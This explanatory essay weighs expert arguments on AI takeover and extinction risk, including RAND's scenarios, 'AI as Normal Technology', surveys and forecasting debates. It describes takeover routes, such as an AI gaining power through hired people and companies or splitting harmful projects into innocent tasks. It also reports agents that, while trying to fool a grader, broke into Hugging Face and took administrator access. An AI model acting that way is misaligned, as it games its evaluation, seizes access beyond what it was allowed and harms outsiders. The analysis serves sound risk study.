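These four requirements are not independent, so multiplying four small probabilities together would be a mistake. An AI that could persuade the managers of a chemical plant would not have to hack the plant, so success at persuasion makes control of physical systems more likely. The ability to run without people is less closely related to the other three. An AI that killed its maintainers too early would soon lose its electricity, and neither persuasion nor hacking could replace them. It would need robots able to do the work of a large part of the industrial economy.

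### Very hard, but not excluded

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be "very hard" for an AI to bring about, though not completely impossible. Each scenario has obstacles that make it very hard, but the team could not rule it out because they could not show that the obstacles would always hold for disease and climate.

The method cannot establish as much as Barrett's verification, which covers every possible case. Vermeer's team examined three scenarios, and an AI might find a route that nobody on the team imagined. Their failure to find a conclusive threat is therefore evidence that extinction would be difficult to cause, but it does not give the guarantee Barrett would want before calling something safe.

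The two positions are otherwise close. Barrett also thinks the danger is not highly likely but cannot be excluded, though he is speaking about superintelligence in general, while RAND's finding concerns extinction by particular means. Barrett wants developers to build systems with guarantees, whereas Vermeer favours measures that would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened anyone, such as smaller nuclear arsenals and better disease monitoring. Vermeer also supports AI safety research, since it would also reduce lesser and more certain harms.

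### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They think this future is the most likely one but admit they could be wrong.

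"AI as Normal Technology" defines power as the ability to modify one's environment, and distinguishes it from capability, which is what a system can do. Modern humans have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. On this view, a machine gains power when people connect it to bank accounts, factories or other machines, or when it makes such connections itself, and higher test scores alone do not give it control of anything.

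Loss of control then takes two steps. An AI's growing capability has to give it power, and the AI has to use that power against people. Those who fear superintelligence tend to regard the first step as unstoppable, so they concentrate on alignment, training an AI to do what its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor instead try to stop capable systems from acquiring power. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they doubt that we can rely much on alignment.

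"AI as Normal Technology" first questions whether alignment can prevent misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the request comes from a marketing department or a fraudster, so it cannot reliably refuse the harmful one. The paper favours relying more on defences such as email filters and secure browsers, and argues that similar defences would also protect people from an AI that pursued harmful aims by itself.

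"AI as Normal Technology" recommends controls that mostly come from older branches of engineering. Least privilege, for example, gives a system only the access its task requires, and a circuit breaker stops it automatically when it crosses a set limit. The paper also recommends formal verification, Barrett's speciality. The July attack gives some support for relying on ordinary controls, since OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm before the breach, but it also shows that a leading company can fail to apply them.

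### The robot that steals paper clips

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would put the machine in the paper-clip story in charge of anything important. In their example, a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paper clips. Its owners would shut it down at once and redesign it. They say organisations generally require a system to work well on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones.

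OpenAI's agents behaved much like that robot when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI eventually stopped the tests and changed its training, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But its staff had seen warning signs for weeks, and the break-in happened while the company was still testing the models. A filter that decides which systems people adopt offers little protection if a system can do damage during testing.

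The essay also predicts that agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period will be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world situations. The July agents were ineffective at what they were trying to do, since they never found a general way to fool the grader, but they were still dangerous to Hugging Face.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk remains unrefuted. They call a risk speculative when its true level may be zero and research could show whether it is. One example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is different, because no research today can reveal whether it will happen.

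That classification seems fair, but it also means new observations should raise or lower the estimate. The events of July removed one reason for thinking the risk was zero, namely that agents would never attack outsiders for the sake of a narrow task, but they did not show that such agents could cause a catastrophe.

### Slow adoption and fast attackers

"AI as Normal Technology" bases much of its reassurance on how slowly technology spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing it into a useful product, and its adoption by people who have to change how they work. Methods can improve quickly, but adoption takes decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign the whole layout, reorganise the work and train people differently. Self-driving cars took more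 than two decades of gradual improvement because each round of learning on real roads could kill people.

AI has spread faster than that by some measures. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 per cent of American adults had adopted generative AI, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that many people counted as AI users hardly use it.

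Their economic argument has held up fairly well. The journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he agreed with them about jobs, citing average economic growth and unemployment below 5 per cent, but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled.

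Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Thompson in May 2026, the month his article appeared, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter that shares the essay's title. They conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", but said their argument about misuse had always rested on the balance between attack and defence. They now think AI might upset that balance for a time, and they do not expect the transition to be smooth by default. They list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems at real risk.

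They were writing about human attackers, but the same reasoning applies to an AI that breaks into computers by itself. Such an AI can use a server without waiting for the server's owner to adopt AI, as the July agents did two months later. Slow adoption delays the point at which people hand important decisions to AI, but it doesn't delay an agent that takes access for itself.

### Forecasting world events

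The essay makes predictions that events could prove wrong, which is unusual for a statement of a worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They added that this applied "particularly" to teams of people and "especially" to people who have simple automated tools.

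They based both predictions on what they call irreducible error. Some outcomes depend so much on chance that no forecaster can do much better than the best people already do. Suppose the facts anyone could know before an election give one candidate a 70 per cent chance. A perfect forecaster would say 70 per cent. A common way to score forecasts takes the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, so that lower scores are better. The perfect forecaster's expected score is

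0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

Someone who says 60 per cent can expect to score 0.22, which is only slightly worse. If trained people are already that close to the limit, even a far more intelligent machine could do only slightly better.

The results from 2026 are mixed. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won it before. On a separate set of questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025, but by spring 2026 the gap was already small.

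The Cup is only weak evidence against the prediction, because AI competed against a large field of individuals rather than a trained team, and luck affects who wins any one contest. The team comparison is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, and there AI has not outperformed people. The two sides would tie if both had reached the limit that chance sets on accuracy, but also if the bots were still improving and had only just caught up with the professionals. The gap was about as small in the summer as in the spring, which slightly favours a limit, but two rounds are too few to tell. A clear lead for the bots over the next few rounds, particularly on geopolitical questions, would refute the prediction.

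*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, treats the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already wrong or soon to be. Nobody has yet shown that bots forecast meaningfully better than a professional team, but they caught up so quickly that it is reasonable to expect the forecasting prediction to fail soon.

In a takeover scenario, forecasting as well as human professionals may be almost as useful to an AI as forecasting better than them. Ten professionals need time to work through each question. An equally accurate AI could assess thousands of possible moves in an evening, and an AI with a plan would have many to consider.

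### Persuading people against their own interest

The persuasion experiments of 2026 weaken the essay's reasoning more than its exact prediction. AI moved opinions further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, so human persuaders in general were not near the limit of persuasion. But participants had little or nothing to lose, and the essay had already discounted charity donations as evidence because people often donate voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor made that point about an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus. They wrote it before the Save the Children experiment, so they were not reacting to its results.

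In a fair test, an AI would try to get people to give up something they valued for no good reason of their own, and trained human persuaders would try the same for comparison. The published experiments have had at most one of these features. In the Google DeepMind studies, for example, people staked bonus money, but the researchers compared the model with written cards, not skilled salespeople. Fraud victims do act against their own interest, but in the Indonesian dating scam people wrote many of the messages with AI's help. The literal prediction therefore remains untested. The first good evidence could come from comparing what victims lose to fully automated scams with what they lose to scams run by people.

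The essay's account of human limits holds up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people's slowness does not matter in most areas, because few tasks need high-speed calculation or fast reactions. But when researchers limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, the coached debaters matched it, so speed seems to have mattered a lot in one of the two areas the essay had picked out. Narayanan and Kapoor were unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. They could count slow typing among these, but each weakness they exclude leaves fewer results that could prove the prediction wrong.

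"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that keeping control of AI would be much easier if superhuman persuasion turned out to be "an unfounded concern". The concern no longer looks unfounded for opinions and small donations. It is still unknown whether AI could persuade people to make large sacrifices, and the essay's confidence about control depends partly on the answer.

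### Resilience instead of restriction

If dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, preparing for them is the most useful thing to do. This is the idea behind resilience, the central policy in the original essay and the May 2026 update. Resilience means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. The main alternative is nonproliferation, keeping powerful models out of most people's hands.

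Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation partly worked for nuclear weapons because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. In their view, AI has no equally effective bottleneck. They think open models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so a ban on release would delay proliferation by only that long. For a longer delay, a government would have to license models and control what researchers publish, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls.

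The best example in "AI as Normal Technology" comes from software security. For years, automated tools have found flaws on a scale that no unaided person can match. Anyone, including criminals, could download these tools, but the tools helped defenders more because defenders know their own systems and can fix the flaws they find. During the transition, though, teenagers could for a time bring down some of the world's largest websites.

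Unlike those tools, a language-model agent can use the flaw it finds without a person directing it. The example is therefore good evidence that defenders can adapt, but weaker evidence about how much damage would happen first. Hugging Face did shut the agents out, but only after they had gained administrator access, and few hospitals have security teams as good as a technology company's.

The plan also needs governments to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the American one has done little. Resilience requires money from legislators, cooperation between agencies and help for thousands of small organisations, and they describe the federal government as not well known for competence at such tasks. This weakens the reassurance in the original essay, because the time that slow adoption leaves to respond helps only if someone uses it.

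Some resilience measures could also interfere with other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor say that wide access to open models strengthens defenders and keeps a few companies from gaining too much power, but would be a mistake if uncontrollable superintelligence were possible. Anyone who gives that possibility even a modest chance will find open access less attractive than they do. Better security for hospitals and power grids doesn't have this drawback, and would help against both criminals and runaway agents.

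### Other updates to "AI as Normal Technology"

The authors have clarified their position several times without abandoning it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they complained about people who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing, since they thought one product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By the same standard, a single alarming incident should not either, though the July attack is more informative than a product launch because it bears directly on one step of their argument.

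They have also found common ground with people who expect much faster change. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI quickly improves itself to superintelligence. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) agreed that AI would remain a mostly normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence arrived, if it did. They expected models to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. The benchmark prediction is well on its way to coming true, since METR already finds that AI's abilities are getting harder to measure. The prediction about real-world tasks still has three years to run.

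In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay that finds, on early evidence from two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In an earlier essay, they accepted that they could be wrong about AI's ability to speed up its own development without limit, and called for early-warning systems. Those systems are overdue if Amodei is right about how much AI now contributes to building its successors.

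According to a participant in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over. Agents now do a good deal of software work with little preparation, but "fairly general-purpose" is vague enough for both sides to claim they were right.

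### Milton Mueller on intelligence and physical power

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, attacks the takeover scenario more directly. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that December, he calls artificial general intelligence an illusion that distorts and distracts the governance of digital technology. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) summarises an earlier version, in which Mueller argued that the fear of extinction rests on three fallacies: that a machine could have general intelligence like a person's, that machines would have human goals and a wish for self-preservation, and that superior calculating ability would give a machine unlimited control over resources and institutions.

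Mueller's strongest point is about control. A chess program can beat every grandmaster without gaining any control over its building's electricity supply. Physical things take time to build and move, other people own most of them, and better reasoning does not change either fact. The same limit makes it hard to hide and power thousands of copies of a large model. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, though they stress the controls people can build, while Mueller stresses how little intelligence achieves by itself.

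His other two points weaken the scenario less. The case for instrumental convergence does not depend on human desires, so it applies equally to a machine that feels nothing. An AI also does not need general intelligence to cause trouble, since a system that was good only at hacking and persuasion could still take over servers.

The word "unlimited" also makes the claim easier to defend than it should be. To gain lasting power, an AI would need more resources than its opponents could take back, which might be far less than all of them. Many human rulers have been very hard to remove, though none had unlimited control of resources.

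### Acting through people and companies

All three arguments leave out power exercised through other people. A president or chief executive does not personally mine coal or guard a building, but has power because others carry out instructions. An AI might gain power the same way. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, makes this its main reply to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, published a month after RAND's report. It argues that an AI could change what people believe, obtain money and hire people, and that RAND was overconfident.

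The reply is a strong argument against the idea that an AI would be confined to its computers. A company can rent a data centre, buy electricity and employ guards, and most of its staff would not need to know who set its strategy. An AI cannot itself own a company, but an owner who always followed its advice would give it much the same reach. The people involved would be earning wages for ordinary work and would not have to act against their own interest, so the essay's untested prediction about persuasion offers little protection here.

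But people and companies also create most of the obstacles. Banks check identities, tax offices expect accounts and employees talk to journalists. It is harder to hire someone to do visible harm to their neighbours than to install servers. An AI could split a harmful project into tasks that each looked innocent, but a larger project would leave more records and involve more people who could work out its purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that they had these institutional controls in mind.

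The Observatory goes further and argues that an AI could easily cause human extinction once it controlled a society. It could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and it would not need to hurry because it could expect to stay in charge. This lack of time pressure is a problem for RAND's reasoning, because remote communities can wait out a plague but might not be able to hide indefinitely from an AI that governed everywhere else. The weakness of the Observatory's argument is that it assumes the AI already has control, which the sceptics consider the hardest part to achieve.

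RAND asked about extinction, so it did not study takeover separately. An AI that wanted only lasting power would not need to aim to kill everyone. It also would not need to run without human maintainers, because the people under its control would keep the power stations and chip factories working. That removes two of RAND's four requirements, including the one that existing technology is furthest from meeting. A takeover could therefore be considerably easier than extinction, although the AI would still depend on workers who might refuse to continue.

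## Why experts disagree

RAND and the Existential Risk Observatory considered the same scenarios and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Individual experts are even further apart. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists their estimates of p(doom), the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, which range from 0 per cent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy). LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, so ignorance of the technology can't plausibly explain their disagreement.

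These numbers are less reliable than they look. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that nobody has a standard method for calculating them, and that "doom" can mean extinction, a permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation. People also introduce errors when they repeat the numbers. LeCun's figure of zero seems to have been rounded, because Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a post in which LeCun put the risk below 1 per cent. Hinton explained in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50 per cent, but that he usually said 10 to 20 per cent to allow for the opinions of people who worry less.

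### What surveys of researchers find

The best-known experts may not be typical of the field. In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), more than half of the respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Seventy-two per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

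Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the previous round, in which half the respondents gave 5 per cent or more, framed the question. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. The criticism has some merit, since respondents have to give a number for the probability of extinction even if they had never thought about it before.

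Survey results look very different when the question is open-ended. Nature's feature *AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?* (April 2026) covered a survey that asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that 3 per cent named existential risk, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use, 10 per cent for general misuse, 9 per cent for misinformation and 7 per cent for job losses.

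That headline overstates the result. Opinion was scattered, since only 11 per cent gave the most common answer, and a researcher who names fraud as the biggest worry may still see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The two surveys are compatible if many researchers consider the danger real but remote, or have an estimate of its probability that they seldom think about.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

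Field wanted to know what causes these differences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety. They rated nine statements and reported how well they knew various technical ideas.

The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The table gives average answers by profession, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

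| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The professions differ much more about whether people could shut an AI down than about whether it would try to preserve itself. Many academics apparently expect an AI to resist being shut down but still expect people to succeed. In the terms used for the takeover scenarios, they disagree with safety researchers more about an AI's opportunity than about its disposition. But only about ten safety researchers replied, and most of them had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

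Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety worried less. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people) at least fairly well, 15 per cent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

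In the survey, 21 per cent of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and others had heard of it or knew a little about it. The survey's summary incorrectly says that only 21 per cent had heard of it.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI could equally be more likely to read about its dangers. Field's experiment gives his explanation little support. Participants read a short passage, chosen at random, from one of three warnings about technology or from an ordinary news article. None of the passages clearly changed their views, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

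### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a much stronger one in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the results in 2024, and paid 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants to argue with each other for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them.

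The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view.

The sceptics and the worried group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues counted an outcome only if humanity died out, or if the population or the world economy collapsed to a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Even the worried group's change had little to do with the debate. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the political response to AI that spring.

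Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. Both groups also thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant areas by 2100. They differed on what would follow. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

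The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being in that period at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the danger will come this century.

### A crux worked through

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues collected forecasts on 37 cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would find that AI could replicate by itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

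Let *f* be the chance that an evaluator reports this, *a* the chance of catastrophe if it does and *b* the chance if it does not. A consistent person's overall estimate is then

*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*.

The top three rows of the table are the two groups' medians, and the other rows follow from them.

| | Worried | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding by 2030 (*f*) | 25% | 1% |
| Catastrophe if it comes (*a*) | 25% | 1% |
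| Catastrophe if it does not (*b*) | 22.78% | 0.10% |
| Overall estimate before the answer | 23.3% | 0.109% |
| Change if the finding comes | +1.7 points | +0.89 points |
| Change if it does not | −0.6 points | −0.009 points |

A positive finding would multiply the sceptic's estimate by nine but slightly widen the gap between the pair, from 23.2 to 24.0 percentage points. The ratio between their estimates would fall from more than 200 to 25. Each of these numbers is a separate median, so no single participant necessarily holds all of them. For the median pair of real participants, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 per cent.

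The worried group hardly changes its estimate because its members expect the danger to come whether or not an evaluator detects it by 2030. Questions about alignment mattered far more to this group, whose median estimate would fall to 2 per cent if researchers solved alignment. The sceptics paid more attention to lethal technologies and to AI seeking power in the real world. Evidence that changes one side's estimate can therefore have little effect on the other's.

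As of early December 2026, no evaluator appears to have reported all three abilities together, but there is evidence for parts of that finding. Models in Palisade's tests copied an AI onto weakly defended servers when told to, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access without being told to, though they soon lost it. With three years left, a 1 per cent chance that an evaluator will report all three together looks much too low.

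Suppose the sceptic now gives it 50 per cent and keeps the other two numbers. The overall estimate becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55 per cent, or one in 180 instead of about one in 900. The same change would take the worried person's estimate only to 23.9 per cent. By the sceptics' own figures, the events of the past two years should have raised their estimates considerably, but nowhere near those of the worried group.

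They might not change their views even that much. Rosenberg and colleagues note that someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely may expect a positive finding to meet the criteria only technically. Some people responded to the Hugging Face attack in this way, treating it as a product of the test conditions, while others treated it as a warning.

Barrett and Yampolskiy disagree about whether accidents change minds. In the interview with Thought Economics, Barrett says people around him talk of needing a "Goldilocks" bad experience, serious enough to make others take the risks seriously but presumably not too serious to recover from. Yampolskiy collected a large database of AI accidents and found that none made any difference. He compares them to vaccinations, because people survive each one and worry less about the next. So far, the July attack better fits the hope Barrett describes. It led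 OpenAI to pause some training and contributed to Amodei's change of mind, although the industry as a whole has not slowed.

### Whose forecasts have held up

If one side had a much better record of predicting AI, that would be a reason to trust it more. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading the company leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given good predictions.

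Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, a higher score than most forecasters expected. By September it had reached 94 per cent. Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected AI to have little effect on growth or employment by now.

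The record of individual predictions looks worse for the optimists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had reached verdicts on five prominent predictions by August, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Hinton's forecast about the end of radiologists and Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. Five is a very small sample, and the site deliberately picks the most publicised predictions. Todd's figures are better evidence about typical forecasts, although he chose the measures and had argued for fast progress himself.

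*AI 2027*, an especially aggressive scenario of rapid self-improvement, turned out to be only moderately too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable targets had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75 per cent, and Todd puts it at 70 to 90 per cent.

In a tournament before the 2023 debate, superforecasters expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it did so in 2025. Most of the sceptics in the debate were superforecasters, so the sceptics' median date of 2450 for AI taking over from humans deserves less trust.

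But faster progress does not settle the argument about catastrophe. One of the 37 questions was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20 per cent chance and the worried group 10 per cent, and it has clearly happened. Yet both groups had said in advance that it would barely affect their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The sceptics' estimate would stay at 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's would be 20 per cent, slightly lower than if AI had failed.

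### What "realistic" and "today" mean

Some of the disagreement is about words, since an expert can call a takeover unrealistic and still want the same precautions as a worried colleague. Barrett considers a threat from superintelligence highly uncertain rather than highly likely, and several of the 2023 sceptics took a similar view. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ if the chance that AI kills most people were 25 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

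Researchers and the public can interpret the same risk estimate differently. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, a p(doom), or estimated probability of AI catastrophe, of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, whereas the public hears it as they would a warning from an aircraft maker's head of safety. Neither reading is mistaken, because an estimate can be very rough and still be far too high for anyone to accept in a plane.

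Experts' estimates also depend on how disaster is defined. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of people within five years, the sceptics' median was 1 per cent, several times their figure for existential catastrophe, and the worried group's was 32 per cent. A takeover that left most people alive would not count as either outcome, so low estimates on these questions are poor evidence that AI could not gain power.

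The word "today" can also cause confusion. Axios reports general agreement that current chatbots are not plotting to end the world. Someone who says so may be describing the products people can buy, while an employee who has seen an unreleased model is describing a different system. Barrett thinks general intelligence could be one year away or a hundred, so agreement about current chatbots gives him little reassurance about next year.

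### Aims and power

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree most sharply about whether AI would have aims of its own. In a 2019 article for Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, that humans got this drive from evolution, and that an AI would not have it unless someone built it in. Yampolskiy says of superintelligence that "it's not a tool, it's an agent". In his view, people can negotiate over nuclear weapons because a human has to use them, but a superintelligence would have completely different wants, and nobody would know how to influence it.

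Hinton argues that an AI able to set its own subgoals will discover that more control helps with almost any task, even if it has no desire for power. The July attack fits this account best. The agents showed no wish to rule anybody, as LeCun would expect, but they collected administrator rights because these seemed useful for passing a test. Barrett did not think the models of about 2025 were agents, though he expected that a general intelligence would be one.

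An AI would need the means to achieve a harmful aim, and the 2023 participants started from different views of what intelligence can do. The worried group pointed out that many large mammals died out on most continents when humans arrived. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They stressed that an AI would need physical abilities as well as mental ones, and that some tasks would still require people.

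Hinton sides with the worried group. In a 2024 BBC interview, he asked how many examples there are of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and gave the example of a baby and its mother. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote the same year that before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than us, researchers needed a hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat. He meant understanding of the physical world, so AI's success in mathematics does not refute him.

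The comparison with mammals is weaker than it sounds. People run the power stations that AI depends on, design AI and can read its reasoning, and mammoths had none of these advantages over humans. But the sceptics assume a world that changes slowly, and software can copy itself in an hour. Barrett is optimistic that people can adapt. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that adapting takes repeated attempts, while a safeguard against something that could kill everyone must never fail.

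### Who has to prove what

A sceptic quoted in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* accepts that a doomsday scenario is possible but says nobody has shown him how it would happen. He argues that the burden of proof falls on those who want the state to intervene when basic freedoms are at stake. Yampolskiy places that burden on developers and argues that they should not build a superintelligence unless it can be proved safe.

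Estimates of the risk can depend on whether experts count the steps needed for catastrophe or those needed for safety. Sceptics in the 2023 study listed the many things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. One worried participant answered that survival also requires many things to go right. If a catastrophe needs five independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance, its probability is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. If safety needs five independent safeguards to hold, each with a 90 per cent chance, the probability that all five hold is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance of failure. The two estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of about 13, although none of the individual guesses sounds extreme.

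Both lists skew estimates of the danger. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps towards a catastrophe makes the danger look too small, because the steps, like RAND's four requirements, are rarely independent. The list of safeguards makes the danger look too large, because it assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, although a second safeguard may catch what the first one missed.

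One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the worried group relies on long theoretical arguments because it has to explain why the future will differ from everything seen before. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with a good forecasting record is a strong sign that it is wrong too. This reply was more convincing in 2024, before those forecasters' record on AI turned out to be poor. The incidents of 2026 have also provided evidence on some questions that had been theoretical, particularly whether agents will take access that nobody gave them.

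Brookings takes a position between the two, arguing that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks but need to understand the existential threat before AI approaches general intelligence. This works only if policymakers get enough warning to change priorities, and experts disagree about whether they will.

### Colleagues and money

People also take their views from those around them. For both groups in the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions was whether people they respected would change their minds. If superforecasters changed their minds, the sceptics' median would rise to 1 per cent, the same as after a positive finding on replication. If respected alignment researchers changed theirs, the worried group's median would fall to 6 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants mostly expected their peers to have good reasons for changing their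 minds. That is sensible for an individual, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, evidence may take a long time to change the group's view.

Money is a more popular explanation. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings about extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Alexander considers such explanations clearly false. He points out that experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned, and that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

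Alexander's evidence is strong against the claim that the companies invented the fear, but weaker against Ahmed's charge, since a sincere warning can also be self-serving. Companies can also have a financial reason to play down the risks, because a company whose product frightens regulators may lose sales. Field's industry respondents were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

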